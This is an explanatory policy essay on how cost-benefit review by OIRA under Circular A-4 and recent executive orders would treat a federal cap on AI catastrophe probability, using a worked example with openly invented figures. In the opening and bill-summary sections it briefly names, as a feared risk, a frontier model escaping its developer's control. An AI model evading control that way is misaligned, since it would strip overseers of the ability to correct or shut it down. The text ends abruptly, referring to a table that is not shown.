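# Cost-Benefit Review of a Federal Limit on AI Catastrophe Risk: OIRA, Circular A-4 and the Valuation of Extreme Outcomes

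## What it means to put a limit on catastrophe risk through cost-benefit analysis

Most major US federal regulations go through a cost-benefit review before they take effect. The agency behind a regulation estimates its costs and benefits, in dollars where it can, and sends the analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OIRA's staff assess whether the benefits justify the costs, using Circular A-4, a set of instructions that OMB issued in 2003 and replaced in 2023. In 2025, the White House ordered the 2003 version back into use.

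Agencies have long applied cost-benefit analysis to hazards such as air pollution and car crashes, which kill people every year in numbers that analysts can count. Frontier artificial intelligence, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, poses a different sort of hazard. Some researchers and legislators fear that a very large number of people could die if such a model helped someone build a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. No AI disaster on that scale has happened, and a regulation would aim to reduce the probability of one. Its drafters would have to decide how low that probability should go, and cost-benefit analysis is one way to decide.

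### How a federal rule comes about

An agency can write binding rules only if Congress has passed a statute that gives it that power and tells it what to achieve. Section 553 of title 5 of the US Code, part of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, sets out the usual steps. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and considers public comments. It then answers the important comments and publishes a final rule with its reasons. Anyone the rule harms may challenge it in court. Presidential executive orders also require the agency to send drafts of its most significant rules to OIRA.

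A bill now in Congress shows how this might begin for AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced by Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. That official would have 180 days from enactment to issue regulations on the safety plans that large AI developers must write, and each regulation would have to follow section 553. That is a tight schedule for a proposal, a comment period and a final rule.

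For a major rule, the agency also writes a regulatory impact analysis estimating the rule's costs and benefits. It first describes the baseline, which is what would happen without the rule. It then sets out several versions of the rule, estimates the costs and benefits of each relative to the baseline, and subtracts costs from benefits to get each version's net benefits. Comparing the versions with each other matters as much as comparing them with the baseline, because a rule can be worth having in one form and wasteful in a stricter one.

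### What a numerical limit has to specify

A numerical risk limit is the highest probability a rule allows for a harm of a given size. The best-known figures come from nuclear power. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, which compares AI with four older industries, Behrens and Özcan report that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission looks for a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and a chance of a large radioactive release below 1 in 1,000,000.

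The core-damage figure applies per reactor per year, so a hundred reactors that each just met it would together have about a 1 in 100 chance of an accident each year. Similarly, if ten AI developers each ran a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of causing a disaster, and their risks were independent, the public would face a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000. The drafter of an AI limit therefore has to specify whether it applies to a model, a company or the whole industry, as well as the size of the harm and its probability.

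### Federal AI law in December 2026

No federal statute or regulation caps the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, described the states on 2 December as acting "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation". Several bills would change that, but they define the harm without limiting its probability.

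The FRONTIER Act comes closest to setting a federal limit on catastrophe risk. It treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, through certain routes such as help with a weapon or a model's escape from control. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", which the bill does not define numerically. Private auditors licensed by the Commerce Department would judge whether the very largest developers had achieved acceptable mitigation, which the bill defines as enough to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of each. This is already a cost-benefit test, and an Under Secretary might try to turn it into a figure when writing the minimum requirements for safety plans. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's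 office describes the rulemaking power as narrow, and a developer would have grounds to contest the attempt.

Trahan is also reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report relayed by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. She published an outline of the new version on 19 November but had not released bill text by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That article mainly covers the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules requiring companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Such a requirement may well lower the chance of a disaster, but it doesn't set a limit on that chance.

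Other proposals follow the same pattern. Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (September 2026). The AI developer Anthropic has lobbied for a bill with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, under which a federal judge would decide whether to halt a release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, a mid-November 2026 survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, covers a wider range of proposals, including a bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar that would ban the release of AI "superintelligence". As the firm describes them, none of the frontier-safety bills sets a probability ceiling.

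The executive branch has preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the other three. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its text states that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". Even if they became law, the four steps would determine who checks a company's safety work but not how safe the company has to be. Because the accord is a promise by companies, OIRA has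 no rule to review.

A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days to report to the president on AI risks. Its subjects include standards for advanced models and the consequences of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The term comes from an executive order of 29 September that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order puts no obligation on private parties, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

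It is hard to predict whether Congress will act. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a survey of 24 US experts, who rated comprehensive federal measures unlikely within five to ten years. But the survey was conducted in January and February 2025, well before the AI hacking incidents of 2026 and the November elections that gave Democrats both chambers from January. Trump still holds the veto and has said that regulation should not stifle AI. A numerical limit is therefore hypothetical, and we have to invent one to see how cost-benefit review would affect it.

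### The example rule

All the numbers in this example are invented, and they are round to make the arithmetic easy to follow. They are not estimates of AI risk or the cost of safety.

Suppose that, without a rule, the chance in any year that AI causes an event killing 1 million Americans is 1 in 1,000. An agency with the statutory authority considers two caps on that chance for the industry as a whole. Option A caps it at 1 in 10,000 and costs $5 billion a year. Option B caps it at 1 in 100,000 and costs $9 billion a year. Suppose also that companies would reduce the risk exactly to the cap.

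The benefit of each option is the average number of deaths it prevents each year. A 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a million deaths amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year, although almost every year would have none. Option A reduces expected deaths to 100 a year and Option B to 10. Agencies convert the prevented deaths to dollars using the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total people would pay for small risk reductions that add up to one expected death avoided. The example uses a round $10 million.

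| Invented figures, per year | Chance of the event | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule (baseline) | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Option A | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 900 | $9 billion | $5 billion | $4 billion |
| Option B | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 990 | $9.9 billion | $9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Step from A to B | | | 90 | $0.9 billion | $4 billion | −$3.1 billion |

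Both options pass if the analyst compares them only with the baseline. Option B costs about $9.1 million for each expected life it saves, less than the $10 million VSL, so an official who saw only B would approve it. But A provides most of B's benefit at a lower cost. As the last row shows, the 90 extra lives B saves cost $4 billion, or about $44 million each, so an analyst who follows the method recommends A.

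The same reasoning works for any cap. Let p0 be the yearly chance without a rule, p the cap, N the number of deaths, V the VSL and C(p) the yearly cost of meeting the cap. Then:

Net benefit = (p0 − p) × N × V − C(p)

With a million deaths at $10 million each, N × V is $10 trillion, so cutting the yearly probability by 1 in 10,000 is worth $1 billion a year. The agency should keep tightening the cap as long as the next cut of that size costs less. Option A leaves a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, so even a rule that made the event impossible would add only $1 billion a year in benefits over A. A cap of 1 in 20,000 might still beat A if the extra safety cost less than $0.5 billion a year.

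This procedure produces the tolerable probability as a result. If engineers could deliver Option B for $5.5 billion, its net benefit would rise to $4.4 billion and the recommended limit would become ten times stricter, even though nobody's view of the danger had changed. If both options cost more than $10 billion, the analyst would recommend no cap, and the 1 in 1,000 chance would remain.

A safety-first regulator starts instead with a judgement, for instance that no industry may expose the country to more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of losing a million people, and adopts Option B. Cost then matters only for finding the cheapest way to comply, and the limit would be the same at $9 billion or at $50 billion. Defenders of the cost-benefit order can reply that the extra $4 billion might save 400 expected lives in some other programme at $10 million each, against 90 here. They can also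 ask why the limit is 1 in 100,000 and not 1 in 50,000, which is awkward for the regulator to answer without mentioning cost. Defenders of the safety-first order can reply that average yearly deaths are the same for a million deaths in one year as for 1,000 deaths in each of a thousand years, but a country might not recover from the first.

The FRONTIER Act's test differs from both because it weighs a model's total benefits against its risk, without considering what the next increment of safety would cost. In the example, the risk without any rule amounts to $10 billion a year. If AI were worth more than that to the country, a literal reader of the test could find the 1 in 1,000 chance acceptable and reject Option A, even though it would leave the country $4 billion a year better off. An auditor might read the test more strictly, and the bill applies it model by model, but the wording permits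 the lenient reading.

### What could overturn the result

The result depends most directly on the number of deaths. If the event killed 10 million people instead of 1 million, moving from A to B would save 900 expected lives, worth $9 billion, for the same $4 billion, and B would have the higher net benefit. With 1 million deaths, B would also have the higher net benefit if the VSL were above about $44 million, or if B cost less than $0.9 billion more than A.

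The baseline probability mostly affects whether to have a limit at all, and it is the input with the least evidence behind it. If the baseline is raised from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, Option A saves 9,900 expected lives a year, but moving from A to B still saves 90, because that step depends only on the two caps. If the chance without a rule were already 1 in 10,000, Option A would cost $5 billion and save nobody.

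Timing does not affect the example because costs and deaths fall in the same year. If companies had to spend now to prevent a disaster decades away, analysts would apply a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they reduce future costs and benefits, and this would lower the value of every life in the table. Risk aversion would favor a stricter cap, because the table values a small chance of a million deaths at exactly its average, and people may be willing to pay more than that to avoid such a loss. Option B would be the better choice only if they valued the step from A to B at nearly four and a half times its expected benefit.

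## How OIRA reviews a rule, and which rules escape it

Suppose the agency in the example drafts Option A, the cap of 1 in 10,000 a year. It has to submit the draft to OIRA for review before it can publish even a proposal. *Executive Order 12866*, which President Clinton signed in September 1993, sets out this procedure and has governed regulatory review, with amendments, ever since. An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. It cannot override a statute, and this one gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

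### From draft to publication

OIRA may review only "significant" rules. A rule is significant if it may have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or materially harm the economy, jobs, public health or a few similar interests. It is also significant if it may conflict with another agency's actions, change the budgetary impact of grants or benefit programmes, or raise novel legal or policy issues. Each agency sends OIRA a list of its planned rules and marks the ones it considers significant, and OIRA has 10 working days to add others. Option A costs $5 billion a year, fifty times the $100 million threshold. A much cheaper AI limit would almost certainly qualify too, because a legal ceiling on the probability of a disaster would raise novel issues.

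The agency submits the draft text of every significant rule, with an explanation of the need for it and an assessment of its costs and benefits. For rules above the $100 million line, it must also submit the underlying analysis, with figures where feasible, analyse "potentially effective and reasonably feasible alternatives" and explain why it prefers its own choice. An agency that wanted Option B would therefore have to compare it with Option A and explain why it was spending another $4 billion a year to save 90 more expected lives.

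OIRA then has 90 days. The OMB director can extend the review once, by up to 30 days, and the agency head can ask for more time, with no stated limit. OIRA normally reviews a rule twice, first as a proposal and then in final form, but it must finish the second review in 45 days if it has already seen the analysis and the facts have not materially changed. Between the two reviews, the public should in most cases have at least 60 days to comment. Even without drafting time, those periods add up to 195 days, more than the FRONTIER Act's 180. Where a statute sets a deadline, the agency has to leave OIRA time for its review only "to the extent practicable", so in practice everyone involved would have to work faster.

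Companies and advocacy groups can lobby OIRA during the review. Only the OIRA administrator or a designee may talk with outsiders who approach the office about a rule, OIRA must invite the agency to any meeting, and a public log records who met whom and about what. After publication, the agency must identify the changes OIRA suggested. If OIRA persuaded an agency to loosen a cap from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, the public record should show it.

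If OIRA objects to a draft, the administrator can return it with a letter citing the provision of the order at issue, and an agency head who disagrees must reply in writing. The agency may not publish the rule until OIRA clears it, waives review, or lets the review period expire without returning the draft. Disputes that the administrator cannot resolve go to the president, or to the vice president at the president's request. Only the OMB director, the head of the issuing agency, or the head of another agency with a significant interest can start that process, so an AI developer could not. The president could therefore approve a strict AI limit over OIRA's objection, if the statute allowed it.

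### What "justify" requires

The order allows an agency to adopt a rule only upon "a reasoned determination that the benefits of the intended regulation justify its costs". President Reagan's 1981 order, which Clinton's replaced, required benefits to "outweigh" costs. "Justify" is looser, and the same clause recognises that some costs and benefits are difficult to quantify. Option B easily meets the current standard, even on the monetised figures.

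But the order also states that agencies should choose the approach that maximises net benefits, unless a statute requires another, and that favours Option A. An agency that wanted Option B would have some room to make the safety-first argument about losses from which a country might not recover, because the order's definition of net benefits includes public safety, distributive impacts and equity. Whether OIRA accepted the argument would depend a good deal on who was running the office.

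Statutes take precedence over OIRA's review at every stage. If Congress wrote the 1 in 100,000 cap into law, or forbade the agency to consider cost when setting it, the agency would adopt Option B and the review could improve only the details.

### The order in late 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14094 of April 2023 raised the threshold from $100 million to $200 million. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, which restored the old threshold. OIRA's public list of rules under review still used the $100 million threshold in September 2026. In *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025), Jeffrey Clark, then OIRA's acting administrator, called the 1993 order "the primary governing EO" on regulatory review. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute counted 345 rules above the threshold in the government's 2026 list of planned and recently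 completed rules (*The Regulatory Costberg is melting*, 2026).

The practice around the order has changed more than its text. According to JD Supra's *Speeding Up Deregulation*, an OIRA memorandum of October 2025 set a 28-day review period for most deregulatory actions. OIRA would probably review a rule loosening an AI limit faster than it reviewed the limit itself. In *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025), Stuart Shapiro, a dean at Rutgers University, objected that the administration had formally instructed agencies to ignore cost-benefit analysis in certain circumstances. He predicts that a future pro-regulatory president will now have little reason to require detailed analysis of strict safety rules, though a president worried about lawsuits might still want it.

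Trump also used Executive Order 14215 of 18 February 2025 to extend OIRA review to independent regulatory agencies, which the 1993 order had left out. Congress set up these commissions, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, at some distance from the president. As amended, the White House's *Executive Order 12866* (2025) exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its supervision of banks. The Democratic Party's national committees challenged Order 14215 over its effect on the Federal Election Commission, and a federal judge dismissed the case in June 2025 because the committees had not shown a concrete injury. The ruling did not decide whether a president may impose OIRA review on independent commissions.

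The extension changes little for the current AI bills, since they give rulemaking power to the Commerce Department or the Department of Homeland Security, which the order has always covered. It would matter if Congress created an AI commission modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Before 2025, such a commission could have set a probability limit without sending it to OIRA.

### A cap that counts only costs

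Executive Order 14192, which Trump signed on 31 January 2025, added a second hurdle (Federal Register, 2025). For each new regulation, an agency must identify at least 10 existing ones to repeal, unless the law prohibits it, and savings from repeals must offset the new rule's costs. For fiscal year 2025, the total cost of new and repealed rules had to be "significantly less than zero". From fiscal 2026, the OMB director sets each agency an allowance, which may permit some increase in costs or require a reduction. An agency cannot exceed its allowance unless the law requires the rule or the director approves in writing.

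Benefits do not count towards the allowance. Under the guidance, agencies estimate a rule's costs using the methods of Circular A-4, then convert them at a 7 percent discount rate to a present value, the single sum today equivalent to a stream of future payments. OMB's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* applies a perpetual time horizon to every rule, so the present value of a constant yearly cost is that cost divided by 0.07. If the example rule's costs began at once, the results for the two options would be as follows.

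| Invented figures | Net benefit per year | Cost per year | Present value of cost, charged to the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $4 billion | $5 billion | $71.4 billion |
| Option B | $0.9 billion | $9 billion | $128.6 billion |

Option A would leave the country $4 billion a year better off, but the Commerce Department would still have to find $71.4 billion in savings to pay for it. OIRA's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192*, the official accounts for fiscal 2025, puts the entire government's savings at $211.8 billion. Commerce took nine deregulatory actions that year, one short of the number needed for a single new rule, and recorded no savings from them. The Department of Homeland Security recorded $47.7 billion, which would not cover Option A either. Option B would require savings equal to what the Treasury recorded from 118 actions, the largest total of any department.

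The guidance gives agencies some flexibility in finding offsets. A cabinet department counts as one agency, so a repeal in one bureau can offset a rule in another. Agencies can bank surplus savings for later years, and the OMB director can approve a transfer from another agency. But even a rule whose statute forbids considering cost generally needs offsets, which the agency would have to find under its other statutes.

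The 1993 order still applies to repeals, so agencies should repeal only rules whose costs exceed their benefits. Defenders of the cap can fairly argue that it makes agencies look for bad old rules that they would otherwise leave alone. But repealing those rules would be worthwhile whether or not the agency also limited AI risk. The cap changes the outcome only when the agency runs out of bad rules to repeal, and then it either blocks a limit worth $4 billion a year or gives the agency a reason to repeal something useful. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, noted that critics had called the two-for-one version from Trump's first term irrational, and that it contained no language to ensure that agencies maximised net benefits.

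In practice the cap has been looser than its text suggests. American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* (2026) counted 13 new regulatory rules in 2026 by early September, with about $45.9 billion in costs, against 67 deregulatory rules with $1.1 trillion in savings. Among the 64 completed rules above the $100 million threshold, CEI found 25 deregulatory and 12 regulatory, a ratio of about two to one, with the rest exempt or otherwise classified. Agencies can also count smaller repeals and withdrawn guidance towards the required ten, however. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) examined whether the reported savings reflected real deregulation or housekeeping. As of April 2026, halfway through the fiscal year, OIRA's *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025* still described the fiscal 2026 allowances as forthcoming.

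So an expensive AI limit could get through if the White House wanted it. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Trump's New "10-Out, 1-In" Executive Order*, an early and hostile analysis, emphasised how much the order leaves to the OMB director, who sets the budgets and decides which rules are exempt. For an AI rule, that discretion may matter more than the order's numerical limits.

### Security exemptions and the two Commerce Department rules

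An agency would find it hard to avoid both hurdles by presenting an AI limit as a security measure, even if the limit's purpose were to stop terrorists from obtaining a weapon. The 1993 order exempts rules that pertain to "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States", and a limit on what private companies may build for the civilian market does not fit easily into that category. The order does not mention national security as such, and it keeps procurement rules and rules on the import or export of non-defense goods within review even when they touch on foreign affairs.

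The text of Order 14192 is more generous, since it also exempts rules issued with respect to a national security or homeland security function, but the guidance narrows this exemption considerably. The cost-benefit analysis must show that better security is the rule's primary direct benefit. For an ordinary binding rule, OIRA and the agency must also agree that it qualifies for the "good cause" exception in section 553, which lets an agency skip public comment when comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. An agency that had spent months collecting comments on Option A could hardly claim that comment was impracticable, so a carefully prepared rule would fall under the cap while a hurried emergency rule could escape it.

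Because the FRONTIER Act sets a 180-day deadline, its rule would fit the guidance's definition of a statutorily required rule. Commerce could then publish the rule first and find the offsets as soon as practicable afterwards. But Clark warned that this flexibility may not extend to discretionary provisions attached to a required rule. The bill sets no maximum probability, so a cap the under secretary chose to add would probably count as discretionary. Emergency rules also get more time to find offsets but are usually not exempt from them.

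OMB can also create new exemptions. One of its accounting footnotes allows an exemption for rules that save the federal government substantial money, and American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026) found that an agency had claimed it for a rule with billions of dollars in costs.

Two Commerce Department rules are the nearest AI precedents. In September 2024 the department proposed that developers of the largest AI models report regularly on their training runs, safety tests and security. It expected at most 15 companies to meet the threshold and estimated the total paperwork at about 5,000 hours a year, which at any plausible wage is far below $100 million. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a national defense statute, but Commerce still sought public comment, as it would for an ordinary civilian rule. The proposal carried out Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Trump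 revoked that order on the same day as Order 14094, before Commerce had issued a final rule.

The other rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion of January 2025, restricted how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. Export-control law let Commerce issue it without a prior comment period, but it was still subject to review under Order 12866, because the order covers rules on non-defense exports, which include commercial chips. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule, citing burdens on companies and damage to relations with other countries.

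A change of president ended both rules within months. Neither resembled a numerical limit. The reporting rule would have cost so little that review and the cap would hardly have mattered, and the chip rule controlled sales abroad. An agency writing Option A would have to justify far higher costs and would have weaker grounds for an exemption.

### Rules that nobody proposes

OIRA's review starts when an agency decides to act. If no agency drafts Option A, the 1 in 1,000 chance remains, and no official has to write an analysis explaining why.

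Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, regards this as the main obstacle to using cost-benefit analysis on catastrophic risks, more serious than any flaw in the method. Courts, Congress, the White House and interest groups shape what agencies work on, and formal comparison of the costs and benefits of possible projects plays almost no part. A system that only restrains agencies would work well if agencies tended to regulate as much as they could. Some economists have argued that they do, because officials want bigger budgets and wider powers. Livermore replies that an agency head's pay does not rise with the agency's budget, and that the law burdens action far more than inaction. An agency must gather data, answer comments and survive litigation to issue a rule, while courts rarely force it to issue one.

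He gives several reasons why agencies would neglect catastrophes in particular. Responsibility is often scattered or missing, and he noted in 2022 that no agency had taken the lead on advanced AI. Most of the potential victims are foreigners or people not yet born, who cannot vote. Small annual probabilities also look negligible over a political career, though he calculates that a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an asteroid strike adds up to about 5 percent over 50,000 years.

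His remedy is a Catastrophic Risk Review that OIRA would lead under a presidential order. Each agency would submit a plan to identify the catastrophic risks within its mandate. Within 300 days of the order, and after public comment, an interagency group would use cost-benefit criteria to recommend regulations or legislation. The draft order names AI among the risks.

Two earlier experiments suggest that OIRA can play this role. Under President George W. Bush, administrator John Graham sent about a dozen "prompt letters", which publicly asked agencies to consider acting on a particular problem. One urged the Food and Drug Administration to move ahead with labels for trans fat in food, and Livermore considers it perhaps the most successful. Under President Obama, a government-wide review of existing rules produced several hundred initiatives with projected net savings of billions of dollars.

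Livermore admits that nobody can easily tell whether those exercises were a good use of agencies' time, since they may have delayed better projects. OIRA is already short of staff, and he would not give it the job without more money. He also concedes that people sometimes overestimate vivid and dreadful risks, so more attention will not always correct a bias towards neglect.

Another objection is that a review based on an executive order lasts only as long as presidents want it, as Order 14094 showed. The review could recommend an AI limit but could not supply the statutory authority to impose one, and its analysts would face the same shortage of evidence about probabilities as any agency writing a rule. The Super Intelligence Force's study is the nearest current equivalent for AI, but its report goes to the president and does not oblige any agency to act. Livermore's proposal would at least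 make each agency write down its reasons for doing nothing, so that others could dispute them.

### The case for exempting whole categories

In *Reforming regulation*, published by the Hamilton Project at the Brookings Institution on 14 October 2026, Leiserson argues for exempting from OIRA's review rules on taxes and on transfer programmes such as Social Security and food assistance. In standard cost-benefit analysis, a payment from one person to another, or to the government, nets to zero because one side's gain cancels the other's loss. For a tax rule, the calculation therefore leaves out the rule's purpose and counts only the paperwork.

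His example is a set of measures the Treasury announced in 2024 against a tax-avoidance strategy used by large partnerships. The Treasury expected the measures to raise over $100 billion in a decade. When the Trump administration moved to reverse part of the initiative, its analysis found only one economic effect, a $163 million saving in compliance costs. By Leiserson's count, transfer rules made up roughly half of the rules subject to OIRA review between 2002 and 2023, so the wasted effort would be considerable. With an exemption, agencies would still publish whatever analysis they thought useful, but OIRA would no longer have to approve the rules. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, quotes a companion piece in which Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant say analysis should inform decisions and help rules survive legal challenge.

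The same argument fits catastrophe rules less well, because their benefits would be missing for a different reason. If the agency could not defend its 1 in 1,000 baseline, the $9 billion benefit of Option A would drop out of the table and leave only the $5 billion cost, much as in the tax example. But the tax benefit is missing because of an accounting convention, so more evidence would not restore it. Circular A-4 does count prevented deaths as benefits, and the gap in the AI analysis would come from ignorance about probabilities, which research might reduce.

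The argument is stronger for harms beyond the deaths themselves. Multiplying probability by deaths by the VSL assigns no value to the collapse of a country's institutions, so if the rule is mainly meant to prevent collapse, the calculation leaves out the main benefit. An analyst could add a rough estimate of that harm. Leiserson himself thinks cost-benefit analysis can be useful where its conventions make sense, as they do for many environmental rules.

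Exemption also has drawbacks. Lienke (2023), in *Justifying Redistributive Regulations*, argued against fully exempting transfer rules and favoured an approach tailored to them. The GAO, Congress's audit office, has pressed the Treasury for more specific cost, benefit and revenue estimates on tax rules. An exempt agency writing an AI limit would have no duty under the order to compare Option B with Option A. The exemption would also cover a rule that loosened the limit, so a later administration could raise the permitted risk from 1 in 10,000 back to 1 in 1,000 without showing OIRA what value it placed on the extra 900 expected deaths a year.

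## Circular A-4 in 2003, in 2023 and after its 2025 rescission

Option A's net benefit of $4 billion a year depends on conventions from Circular A-4, such as leaving foreign deaths out of the main estimate and valuing a small chance of disaster at its expected value. With the invented figures, Option A beats no rule under both the 2003 and 2023 versions, but the choice between Option A and the stricter Option B can depend on which version is in force.

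### From one text to another and back

OMB issued the circular on 17 September 2003, after peer review and public comment. In a comment to OMB, Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA later in George W. Bush's presidency, traced much of its content to guidance from 1996, 1992 and 1988 (Dudley 2023). The circular stayed in force for twenty years under presidents of both parties.

On 6 April 2023, the day President Biden signed Executive Order 14094, OMB published a draft replacement. The public had 74 days to comment and sent 4,498 submissions. An outside contractor chose nine peer reviewers, including Christina Romer, who had chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, and W. Kip Viscusi, an economist best known for his research on the VSL. OMB issued the final version on 9 November 2023 with its *Explanation and Response to Public Input* (2023), which answers the objections at length.

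OMB changed some details in response to the comments but kept the main ideas. The default discount rate rose from 1.7 percent in the draft to 2 percent. OMB also cut most of a summary of research on the VSL because economists had not settled the questions it covered, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). The new version applied from 1 March 2024 to proposed rules and to final rules issued without a prior proposal, and from 1 January 2025 to all other final rules.

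Thirty days later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). Besides imposing the ten-for-one requirement, the order directed the OMB director to revoke the 2023 circular and all its accompanying documents and to reinstate the 2003 one. OMB did so by memorandum on 12 February 2025. In April, OMB director Russell Vought's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) did the same for the companion circular on federal spending programmes, restoring its 1992 text.

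OMB does not appear to have proposed a replacement since. In July 2026, the White House list of OMB memoranda included nothing on Circular A-4 dated after February 2025. OMB published new discount rates in March 2026, but its *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* states that they do not apply to regulatory analysis.

| Subject | 2003 text, now in force | 2023 text, revoked |
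|---|---|---|
| Geographic scope | Main estimate covers US citizens and residents; effects abroad go in a separate estimate | Main estimate can often stay domestic, but may include people abroad in certain situations |
| Default discount rate | 3 percent and 7 percent | 2 percent, with lower rates for the distant future |
| Attitude to risk | Agencies generally value a gamble at its average, and explain any departure | No presumption in favour of the average |
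| Distributional weights | None by default; agencies describe separately who gains and who loses | Optional weights by income; the unweighted estimate is still compulsory |
| Effect on a rare event that kills millions | Counts at its average yearly deaths unless the agency justifies something else | Agency may value preventing it at more than the average |

The bottom row shows how each version's general approach to risk would apply to the kind of event in the example. An agency using the 2023 text could have estimated the certainty equivalent, the sure loss that people would regard as just as bad as the risk, which may be much larger than the average loss.

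### Whether foreign deaths count

So far, the example has assumed that the event kills a million Americans and nobody else. A pandemic that began with an AI-designed pathogen would almost certainly spread to other countries, so the example now assumes that the event also kills 10 million people abroad.

Under the 2003 text, the agency's main estimate covers "benefits and costs that accrue to citizens and residents" of the United States. The agency may also estimate effects abroad, but it reports them separately. Option A's benefit therefore stays at $9 billion in the main table. The agency could list separately the 9,000 expected foreign lives that Option A saves each year, worth $90 billion if each counts at the same $10 million VSL, but that amount would not enter the net benefits used to rank the options.

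OMB gave several reasons for revising this. The old wording contrasted effects on Americans with effects beyond the border, although Americans live abroad and events abroad affect Americans at home. Agencies had also long counted some benefits and costs to foreigners while leaving out others, often without explaining why. OMB added that the global economy and ecosystems had become far more interconnected in the two decades since 2003, and that cooperation between regulators in different countries had grown more important. The revision still let agencies focus on Americans in most cases. The draft listed situations in which counting foreigners might be especially appropriate:

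- Effects on foreigners are a useful proxy for effects on Americans that are hard to estimate directly.
- They are a proxy for national interests, such as security or diplomacy.
- Counting them supports international cooperation, because other countries may respond by regulating too.
- A legal obligation requires or supports a global calculation.

There is a good case that an AI limit would qualify under several of these. Ten million deaths abroad would disrupt trade and could start wars, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate the cost to Americans in dollars.

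If the agency put foreign deaths in the main estimate at $10 million each, Option A's benefit would rise from $9 billion to $99 billion. Moving from A to B would save 990 expected lives a year, worth $9.9 billion, instead of 90, for the same extra $4 billion. The recommended cap would therefore go from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. The two options would have equal net benefits at about 3.4 million foreign deaths, well below the 10 million assumed here.

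Whether an agency counts effects abroad matters most for medium-sized disasters. If an event killed everyone on Earth, Americans would be only about 4 percent of the dead. But at $10 million per life, moving from A to B would be worth about $300 billion a year for American lives alone, so an agency that counted only Americans would still choose B.

### Why a uniform value is disputed

The $99 billion depends on valuing a foreign death at the same $10 million as an American one. Some analysts reduce the VSL for poorer countries, roughly in proportion to income, because people with less money pay less for safety. *Proposed Revisions to Circular A-4*, a comment letter from the conservative Manhattan Institute, asked for country-level figures in rules with global effects, which for deaths would presumably mean a lower VSL in poorer countries.

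The case for scaling depends on who pays for the protection, not on the idea that poor people's lives matter less. If a poor country had to pay for its own protection, a rule that charged it $9 million for each life saved would take money its people would rather spend on food or medicine. But in the example, American companies pay and people abroad get the added safety for free, so the argument is much weaker.

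Another argument for scaling still applies. Under the global count, the step from A to B costs about $4 million per life, while charities estimate that they can prevent a malaria death for several thousand dollars. Anyone who wanted to help people abroad would spend the $4 billion on malaria. Supporters of a uniform value can answer that the agency doesn't have $4 billion to spend on malaria and is choosing between two caps on a risk that American companies impose on others. They can also point out that agencies use a single VSL for rich and poor Americans, and that it is odd to stop doing so for people abroad.

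The table shows the results if the foreign victims' average income is a tenth of the American average, which is another invented figure. Scaling the value in proportion to income gives $1 million per foreign death. The 2023 text's income weights reflect that an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person, and the weight is about 25 at a tenth of the reference income. Applying that weight across borders, which OMB did not tell agencies to do, raises the value to $25 million.

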